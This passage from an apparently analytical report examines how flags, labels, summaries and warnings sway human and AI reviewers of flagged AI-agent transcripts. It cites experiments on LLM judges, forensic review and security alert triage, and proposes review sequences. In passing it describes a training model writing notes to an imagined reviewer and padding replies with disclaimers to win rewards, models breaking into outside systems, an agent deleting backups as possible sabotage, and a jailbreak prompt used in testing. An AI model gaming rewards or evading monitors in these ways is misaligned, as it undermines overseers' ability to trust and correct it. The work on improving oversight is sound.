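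This helps the summarizer pick out relevant details, but its selection depends partly on what the analyst already suspects. A mistake in the first summary could also affect how it interprets the rest. Without summaries, GPT-4o could not complete 11 of the 25 investigations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not complete seven, because of limits on how much text the models can take in.

The people who read Anthropic's 50 cases can partly guard against a slanted summary by reading the transcripts, since a small team could read that many carefully. Nobody could give the same care to the tens of thousands of flags that the filter dismisses each week. A misleading label or summary may therefore cause most of its errors before a person is involved.

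Pistillo and colleagues doubt that human approval offers much protection. They cite a trial in which 86 percent of people's choices matched the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favor. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen that option anyway. If there were two equally attractive options, they would have chosen it half the time. The participants were also choosing between options, not judging whether an AI had misbehaved. The experiments on teachers and aircraft gave little sign that people defer more to a machine than to another person.

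### Context from the agent or an automatic block

Agents can also add their own context. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic thinks the habit spread from tasks whose prompts did mention a reviewer. The model also kept adding disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks to keep the model from relearning these habits.

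Notes like these are part of the transcript, so hiding the monitor's label would not remove them. They wouldn't necessarily help the agent, since in Chen and colleagues' experiment on recommendations, longer accounts of an assistant's own checking made AI reviewers reject more good work. A summarizer could make the problem worse by restating the agent's claims in its own words, because the next reader might mistake those claims for findings.

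Some automated systems act before a person reviews the case. After Claude models gained access to outside companies' computers during security tests, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape its internal test environments. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The reviewer then starts the case knowing that the action was blocked automatically, which is a strong cue that it was serious.

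An automatic block also changes the evidence, because the reviewer has to judge an unfinished action. If a similar classifier had stopped the coding agent at its first attempt to delete a backup, the transcript wouldn't show that the agent would have kept the 30 newest ones, or whether it would have reported the deletion honestly. Blocking may still be the right decision, since waiting for better evidence could mean losing the backups.

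### What the companies have tested

Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kinds of harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts get through the later filters and reach a person. The two rates could be far apart. If the monitors flag 90 percent of attacks, the filters pass on half of those, and reviewers escalate 80 percent of what they read, the whole system catches only 36 percent.

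OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI notes that we learn little from this perfect match if employees notice only obvious misbehavior.

In March 2026, one staff member of METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on April 7 and amended it three days later to clarify that such adversarial testing had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

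None of these assessments measures whether a label or summary changes the next reader's verdict. The experiments on AI judges can't fill this gap, because the companies' filters use their own instructions and the human reviewers are specialists.

GovAI asks companies to report what share of synthetic attacks reach human reviewers, and what share of those the reviewers escalate. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a similar check for important decisions: a company would plant flawed proposals from AI agents and count how many of the proposals people reject. Both measures are hit rates, so the tests would also need harmless cases that look equally suspicious at first, to measure false alarms.

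Charnock and colleagues recommend that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check, among other things, whether flags are escalated and reviewed appropriately. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators.

Outside investigators may struggle with the volume of material just as the companies' own staff do. In the summer of 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

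### Correct flags that people dismissed

Anthropic has reported one kind of mistake by its human reviewers, though in checking the tasks used to train models, not transcripts of agents at work. Automated monitors flag tasks that a model can cheat on or can't complete honestly, and a person decides whether each flag is right. By spring 2026, flawed tasks were appearing faster than the company could deal with them. It froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use, and reinstated those only after fixing them.

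Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags as false positives when the tasks were flawed, so those tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The reviewers did this despite seeing a severity cue. Their workload or their experience of many false alarms could explain it. Anthropic gives no rate for these mistakes. The opposite mistake, removing a sound task, is harder to notice because it causes no visible trouble later.

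Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, so reviewers should miss fewer flaws but will probably send more tasks for repair that don't need it. The trade seems reasonable because the company believes that flawed tasks contribute heavily to misbehavior in its models, while a false alarm mostly wastes some of engineers' time.

In another review, Anthropic used a classifier to search stored conversations between its models and contractors for dangerous biological misuse. Excluding deliberate tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in any of them, according to ai.rud.is. If all 62 were innocent, probably fewer than 5 percent of this classifier's flags are genuine. But reviewers who expected to find nothing might have reached the same result even if a few of the transcripts did show misuse.

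### Security alerts with a known answer

Security teams have worked with automated flags for much longer. Network monitoring software raises an alert when traffic looks like an attack, and an analyst decides whether the attack is real. False alarms are so common that analysts suffer from alert fatigue. As in AI monitoring, every case arrives flagged, but researchers can build test cases from traffic whose attacks are already known.

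Jajodia and colleagues made 135 such cases from two public collections of recorded traffic. They ran two common detection programs over the recordings and compared each alert with the known attacks, which gave them 55 real alerts and 80 false ones. They designed the test for 11 language models. Each model received the alert text and the recorded traffic, could examine the traffic with forensic tools, and had to decide whether the alert was real or false.

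Because most of the alerts were false, accuracy alone would favor a model that dismisses alerts too readily. The test can show whether a model simply accepts alerts, but not how much the alert influenced its verdict, because the models never judged the same traffic without an alert.

Recent benchmarks of alert triage show that AI reviewers don't automatically uphold flags. In one from 2026, a weaker model treated many false alerts as real, while the strongest rejected nearly all of them. In another, a model closed about 90 percent of false alerts, but also closed between a third and a half of the alerts in which an attack was visible.

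The model in the second benchmark had a false-alarm rate of about 10 percent and a hit rate of 50 to 67 percent. Its sensitivity (d') was therefore about 1.3 to 1.7, and its criterion (c) was about 0.4 to 0.6, meaning it leaned toward closing alerts. The table shows what a filter like this would do to the earlier queue of 1,000 flagged cases, 83 of them violations.

| | No filter | Filter closes a third of real cases | Filter closes half of real cases |
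|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases passed on | 83 | 55 | 41 |
| False alarms passed on | 917 | 92 | 92 |
| Share of passed-on cases that are real | 8% | 38% | 31% |
| Real cases closed | 0 | 28 | 42 |

If people had time to read all 1,000 cases, the filter would spare them 825 false alarms but hide 28 to 42 violations. If they could read only about 140, they would find 11 or 12 violations by choosing at random and 41 to 55 by reading the cases the filter sent them. So even a filter that misses half the violations can greatly help a team that can't read everything. But its mistakes are hard to discover because people seldom look at the cases it closed.

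Comparisons between models need care because researchers sometimes have to present the cases differently to get an answer. GPT-5 at first raised policy errors on some of Jajodia and colleagues' cases, so they added a jailbreak prompt. They also gave o3-mini a firmer instruction to use its tools. Differences between these two models and the others could partly reflect the extra instructions.

In a separate set of 25 longer investigations, the same researchers removed assumptions from the questions. One question had asked for the address responsible for a port scan, a search for ways into a computer, and the new version first asked whether there was any evidence of a scan. Fourteen security researchers and professionals judged nine examples and agreed, on average, that the new wording was closer to real investigations. Those with little experience in security teams gave it 3.35 out of 4, and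 the rest gave it 3.22. The scores don't show whether the wording changed anyone's answers. The revised question still directs attention to port scanning, and all 25 investigations involved a real incident, so a leading question could not have led to a false accusation.

The investigations also show that an AI reviewer can fail without being biased for or against the flag. The best model answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 investigations. The strongest models tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

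A network recording usually shows whether an attack took place, but the transcript of the backup deletion doesn't show why the agent did it. The engineer had asked for a cleanup, which suggests an innocent explanation, so a filter biased toward closing cases might well close this one. No human reviewer would then see the label "possible sabotage" or be swayed by it.

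## Ways of presenting cases that have been tested

Leaving a flag out of the file is the simplest way to stop it from swaying a reviewer, but the reviewer then can't benefit when the flag is right, and somebody eventually has to combine it with the rest of the evidence. Most remedies therefore show the reviewer the context at a different time, change what accompanies it, or require the reviewer to do something before accepting it.

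### Evidence first, context later

Forensic scientists developed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. In this procedure, a fingerprint examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its distinctive features before seeing the suspect's print. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the procedure also limits how far examiners may change that analysis after seeing the suspect's print, and they should document any changes.

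The linear approach is meant to prevent circular reasoning, in which an examiner who has already seen the suspect's print finds matching features in a smudge. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI's laboratory moved toward this approach partly because an official investigation found circular reasoning behind the Madrid error.

In 2021 Dror and Kukucka proposed an expanded form that covers other expert decisions. Under its three criteria, described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist would examine the body before reading anything else, and a detective would watch camera footage before reading eyewitness statements.

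The criteria can conflict. In the backup case, the engineer's request to clear out the server is highly relevant, but it also suggests an innocent explanation. It probably belongs at the start anyway, as part of the evidence.

Experimental support for evidence-first ordering is mixed, since the suicide history in the gunshot experiment had more influence when it came last. A clearer advantage is that the procedure leaves a record of the first analysis. It requires someone who knows the context to sort the file and hold parts of it back.

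### A second reader who hasn't seen the first verdict

In blind verification, a second examiner repeats a comparison without knowing what the first one concluded. But if a laboratory sends only matches for verification, the second examiner can guess that the first one found a match. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to include some comparisons that the first examiner had rejected.

Breast screening programs face the same choice when two radiologists read each mammogram, because the second can read it with or without knowing the first one's verdict. Suppose 40 of the women screened have cancer, and each radiologist working alone would find 80 percent of the cancers. The first radiologist misses 8. A second radiologist who reads blind and makes independent errors finds 6 or 7 of those. One who sees the "normal" verdict and defers to it half the time finds about 3.

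With blind reading, however, the two radiologists in this example would disagree about roughly 950 healthy women, and the program would have to call them all back or pay for a third reading. The gain would also be smaller than the example suggests, because real readers share some errors, such as missing a faint tumor that is hard for anyone to see.

A company could do the same with flagged transcripts by having two reviewers read each case separately and sending disagreements to a third. That would double the reading, which is a serious drawback when people can read only a tiny share of the flags.

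### Deciding before the advice appears

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which are ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in three-quarters of the meals.

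In the first design, participants made their own choice, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they had to click a button to get it. The researchers compared these designs with having no AI and with showing the advice and an explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
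|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced the harm from bad advice, but people given bad advice still did much worse than those with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the advice was right, the share of correct answers fell from about 72 percent with immediate advice to 67 percent with the forcing designs. That estimate is rough and the drop could be due to chance, but it would explain why people made fewer mistakes on bad advice without raising their overall accuracy.

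These figures combine all three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so they don't show how much deciding first would achieve by itself. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice, but average ratings for trust and preference did not differ significantly between the two. Buçinca and colleagues emphasize that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, but they base this mainly on correlations between participants' ratings and their performance.

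The benefit also depended on the person. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the forcing designs raised the share who chose both the right ingredient to remove and the right replacement, when the advice was bad, from 2 to 11 percent. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance.

Liu and Gao tried something similar on an AI reviewer of code. The model first judged a function without the static analyzer's notes, then reconsidered with them. This raised accuracy by about 5 points when the notes were true, and no other method they tried made true notes useful. Accuracy rose by about as much when the notes were falsely reassuring, but that test involved fewer functions, so the gain could be due to chance. They tested this only on the functions they used to develop their methods.

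Deciding first could also make reviewers less willing to change their minds. Auditors who learned the partner's view late may have felt bound by their own conclusions, and some language models judged an action more leniently when it appeared as their own previous turn. An AI judge might therefore do better to reconsider in a new conversation, with its first verdict included as a document rather than as its own previous turn. This is a guess, because the self-monitoring experiments tested how models judged their own actions, not their own verdicts.

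### Telling the reviewer to ignore the context

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies for the false expert's note, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The simplest was a one-line prompt instruction to treat any earlier review as possibly unreliable or adversarial and reach an independent conclusion. The second was a checklist that required the judge to work out the task's requirements and cite evidence for each. The third was a short guide to careful judging, based on the judge's earlier runs. The fourth was a second pass that overturned any failing verdict that didn't cite a specific observed failure.

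The first two data columns below show the researchers' measurements. The last two estimate Sonnet's accuracy if the expert were right 50 or 90 percent of the time. These estimates assume that Sonnet is right in 75 percent of cases without a note, that the expert's errors are independent of Sonnet's, and that Sonnet never changes its verdict when the expert agrees.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Accuracy, expert right 50% of the time | Accuracy, expert right 90% of the time |
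|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 72% | 80% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% | 75% | 77% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 71% | 78% |
| Guide from earlier runs | 8% | 13% | 74% | 77% |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% | 73% | 80% |

The warning is the best of the four if the notes are worthless, but it reduces accuracy if they come from a good expert. On these figures, it helps only when the expert is right less than about 68 percent of the time. The checklist looks worse than no remedy when the expert is unreliable, because it prevented few harmful flips and lost about a third of the helpful ones. The second pass had little effect on either kind of flip.

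The 18 percent starting point exceeds Sonnet's overall rate of 11 percent in the main experiment, perhaps because this test weighted the five datasets differently. Brown and colleagues consider their results optimistic because they wrote the warning and the guide knowing what kind of note the judge would face. They argue that developers should calibrate judges instead of blinding them, so that a judge credits a note only when its own investigation supports it. That would be ideal for a judge making the final decision, but none of the four remedies achieved it. For a filter whose verdict goes to someone who will see the note anyway, leaving the note out is simpler and avoids counting it twice.

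Kapetanovic and colleagues separately tested a warning to disregard earlier scores and an instruction to analyze each criterion step by step, using GPT-4.1 on a single summarization task. A made-up history of a failed attempt lowered the score GPT-4.1 gave by 0.43 points with neither instruction, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step analysis. The warning added 6 percent to the text used per judgment, and the analysis added 18 percent.

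The warning stopped the size of the earlier score from affecting GPT-4.1, which had previously given higher scores when the earlier score was higher. The model still marked the text down for having a history at all. A developer who compared only the results for different earlier scores would therefore have concluded that the warning worked.

The same warning was more useful in the compliance test, where GPT-4.1 sorted messaging campaigns into categories. Without the warning, false labels reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 percentage points on the cases the classifier had originally got right. With it, they caused no measurable loss, and the share of correct answers that switched to the false label fell from 10 to 4 percent. The warning also helped GPT-4.1 correct more of the classifier's 222 real errors when it saw the wrong label, raising the number from 25 to 50.

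Step-by-step analysis didn't clearly protect GPT-4.1 from the labels. The same warning failed on one task and worked on another with the same model, so a team would have to test the warning on its own cases. Kapetanovic and colleagues regard leaving irrelevant history out of the prompt as the direct safeguard.

### Marking a record as fallible

A more specific warning can tell the reviewer how the context is likely to be wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) gave AI judges answers that cited internet technical standards and asked them to check whether the cited document was still in force. The judges could see the titles, dates and abstracts of an older and a newer document, along with a line from a record of which documents had been replaced.

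The researchers deleted half of the 48 replacements from the record, which then wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as in force. They also included 48 older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced, and calling one of these "replaced" counted as a false alarm. Each cell in the table gives the number of the 24 replaced documents the judge caught, followed by its number of false alarms among the 48 updated ones.

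| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Record labeled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 18 / 4 | 22 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 24 / 10 | 23 / 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 / 9 | 9 / 4 | 17 / 9 | 17 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 1 |

The plain record made every judge miss documents it could identify from the texts alone. Labeling the record as unverified or incomplete let three of the four judges catch most of these documents again, but it also brought back the false alarms. Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

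After a general warning, the three judges mostly went back to behaving as if they had no record, so the warning had nearly the same effect on them as blind review. The false alarms returned, but the judges could have avoided them by weighing the record against the texts case by case, because the record was right about every updated document.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how many entries are missing. Suppose a collection of answers cites 1,000 replaced documents and 1,000 updated ones, and the record omits only 5 percent of the replacements. At Gemini's rates, the warning would lead to about 44 more catches and 125 more false alarms. A warning that gave the 5 percent figure might balance the two better, but the experiment didn't test one.

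Milder wording of the record made little difference. When the line read "no replacement recorded", which was true, Gemini caught 6 of the 24 documents and GPT-5.5 caught 10. Another version let judges report that the record conflicted with the texts. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24, but the other judges did so three times at most. A form with a box for "the label doesn't fit the evidence" could reveal doubts that some AI reviewers would otherwise leave out.

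### Checking each claim separately

Liu and Gao got their best result with a method they call verify-show, which separates the checking from the main review. One call to the model compares each of the analyzer's claims with the code. The reviewing call then receives the remaining notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicts.

The method and the analysis were fixed in advance, then run once on 300 new pairs of functions. With the method, DeepSeek-chat detected 66 percent of vulnerable functions under false assurances, up from 54 percent. It gained 23 detections and lost 6 (p = 0.002). Accuracy with true notes did not change, so the method didn't simply discard all the notes or make the model flag more code.

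For a second model, Qwen-plus, detection rose from 78 to 84 percent, which could be chance. The model may also have lost some accuracy on vulnerable functions when the notes were true. The method doubles the number of calls, although the checking call is short.

How the second call presents a refuted claim seems to matter. Removing refuted claims raised detection by 6 points on the development set, while listing them as contradicted raised it by 13. Printing the relevant line of code beside each note had no effect on false assurances, even though the line contradicted the note. The model apparently needed a separate instruction to compare the two.

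An earlier candidate had looked better than verify-show. It rewrote each assurance as a claim to verify, and on the first set of functions it raised detection under false assurances from 64 to 82 percent. On a second set, detection rose only from 38 to 45 percent, which could easily be chance. The researchers had chosen this wording because it did best of four on the first set, so some of its lead there was probably luck. Anyone who tests several warnings on the same few hundred transcripts and keeps the best one runs the same risk.

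In the backup case, the checking call could split a note such as "the agent never asked permission, and company policy protects these files" into two claims, then check the first against the transcript and the second against the policy document. It couldn't settle a label like "possible sabotage" this way.

### Changing the queue or the question

An organization can also test its reviewers by adding cases whose answers it already knows. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend putting constructed failures and replays of past near misses into the stream of actions awaiting human approval, then measuring how many the reviewers catch. For past cases, they suggest establishing the right answer through a review with ample time and resources. Comparing that answer with the verdicts people give under their normal workload shows how much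 the workload impairs their judgment.

The suggestion to plant cases is advice, not an experimental result. Planted cases take up reviewers' time, and results accumulate slowly. If 5 of the 50 transcripts that people read each week were planted, collecting 100 results would take 20 weeks. If reviewers caught 80 of the 100, their true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 87 percent.

If every planted case is a violation, reviewers could also learn to condemn more readily, because violations would become more common in the queue. Some planted cases should therefore be innocent actions that look bad.

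Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends that people also check a sample of actions the monitor didn't flag, because checking only flagged actions reveals false alarms but no misses. The sample should include the kinds of case where the monitor is most likely to fail. Estimating the overall miss rate then requires weighting the results to match the normal mix of cases. Jarmak also advises giving reviewers the evidence behind each flag and getting their independent judgment before showing them a recommendation. The advice to get their judgment first is based mainly on the meal experiment, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

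Unflagged cases can also help blind reviewers, if reviewers can't tell them apart from flagged ones. Hiding the label doesn't fully blind a reviewer who knows that every case was flagged. If a third of the cases are unflagged, being in the queue is weaker evidence of guilt. However, a team that can read only 50 transcripts a week would lose a third of its chances to find a violation.

Forensic scientists have a related idea called an evidence line-up, in which an examiner has to pick the right reference print from a set that includes prints known not to match. A reviewer could similarly see the backup deletion among five other large deletions and decide which, if any, need investigation. The other deletions would show what an ordinary cleanup looks like, but they could also make this one look better or worse by contrast.

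Asking opposite questions can show when the wording determines the verdict. An AI judge would be asked in separate calls whether the deletion broke the rules and whether it complied with them, and a person would read the case if the answers conflicted. At the contradiction rates Hwang and colleagues found, a person would read about 57 of every 1,000 cases judged by GPT-5-mini, and more than half of those judged by a weak model. Agreement would rule out only one source of error, since a judge can be consistently wrong. With human reviewers, different people would have to answer the two questions, because anyone who had just answered one would try to be consistent on the other.

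### The backup deletion in order

These remedies can be combined into a sequence for the person reviewing the backup deletion. The file opens with a neutral description: "After an instruction to clear out whatever nobody needs, the agent deleted the 40 oldest of 70 weekly database backups and reported that it had removed old archives." It also includes the full transcript, the company's rules on backups, and, if the transcript is very long, a pointer to the deletion.

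The reviewer then answers an open question, such as "What did the agent do, and did it break any rule?", and estimates the probability that the agent meant harm. The system saves both responses before showing anything else. Suppose the reviewer finds a breach of the backup rules and puts the probability of sabotage at 8 percent.

The flag comes next, with the information needed to weigh it: "The monitor flags bulk deletions that nobody requested. It read only the transcript. Of its last 200 flags of this kind, 16 were sabotage." The track record depends on how reliable the earlier verdicts were. If the people who confirmed those 16 had all seen the label first, the monitor may look more accurate than it is. The file also mentions that the filter agreed but had seen the monitor's label. A separate check confirms or refutes any factual claims in the referral note.

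Finally, the reviewer can revise the verdict but has to give a reason. The reason may cite new evidence, as in "Raised from 8 to 30 percent because the server log shows that the agent switched off deletion alerts." If it cites only the monitor's rating, as in "Raised to 30 percent because the monitor rated it 3 out of 4," a later reader can discount it. Both verdicts stay in the file, so whoever makes the final decision can see what the reviewer thought before and after seeing the flag.

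The steps have very different levels of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Neutral description and raw evidence | Experiments show that slanted descriptions and questions shift verdicts; the benefit of this particular format is inferred |
| First verdict before the flag | Tested in people alongside two other designs, and in one AI reviewer on development data |
| Reason and track record with the flag | AI judges responded to general warnings about a record; the value of exact figures is inferred |
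| Separate check of factual claims | Tested on code, with a clear gain in one of two models |
| Recorded revision | Part of the forensic procedure; any improvement in verdicts is inferred |
| All the steps together | Inferred |

Liu and Gao had the model judge the code first and also gave it separately checked notes. With both, detection under false assurances rose by only 6 points on the development set, about half the gain from checking alone.

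The sequence is too slow for an emergency. If the agent is still deleting files, someone should pause it immediately and review the case afterward, since a pause doesn't require a verdict about motive. An appeal could follow the same order, with the original verdict in place of the flag. The new reviewer would then have to reach a decision before reading the old one, which the no-deference rule for employer health plans doesn't require.

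For the AI filter, the developer can stop after the first verdict, since the human reviewer will see the monitor's flag anyway.

### Hiding the flag at random

A team can test whether its labels help or harm by hiding them at random on cases with known answers. Suppose it has 400 flagged cases, 100 of them violations and 300 innocent. An AI judge first reviews every case without the flag and gets 320 right. It then reviews each case twice more in new conversations, once with the flag and once with a neutral note of the same length. The reviews with the neutral note show how many verdicts change by chance.

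| Change from the first verdict | With a neutral note | With the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts turned wrong, of 320 | 10 | 42 |
| Wrong verdicts turned right, of 80 | 8 | 18 |

In this invented result, the flag caused about 32 harmful flips and 10 helpful ones, but the team still has to adjust for its real mix of cases. Suppose the judge was right at first about 80 percent of both innocent cases and violations, the extra harmful flips were all innocent cases now condemned, and the extra helpful flips were all violations now caught. In a queue of 1,000 cases with 83 violations, the flag would then lead to about 98 more wrongful condemnations and 8 more violations caught. The ratio is about 12 to 1, compared with about 3 to 1 in the test, because innocent cases are much more common in the queue.

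A test of human reviewers would need three groups. The first would see the flag from the start, as most reviewers do now. The second would give a verdict, see the flag, and then give a final verdict. The third would do the same but see the neutral note instead of the flag. Comparing the final verdicts of the first two groups would test whether the new order improves on current practice. Subtracting the third group's harmful and helpful flips from the second group's would estimate how many of each the flag caused.

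With 200 innocent cases in each of two groups, a rise in false alarms from 20 to 34 percent would have a margin of error of about 9 points. Reliably detecting a rise from 20 to 25 percent would require about 1,100 innocent cases per group, and more if a few reviewers judged them all. A small team could realistically detect only large effects among its human reviewers, but it could detect smaller ones in an AI judge, which can read thousands of cases.

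The known answers must not depend on the flag, or reviewers who followed the flag would look more accurate than they were. The backup deletion has no known answer, but a developer could build similar cases that do. The developer would instruct one agent to destroy data while appearing to tidy up and another to do an honest cleanup, then keep the pairs whose transcripts look most alike.
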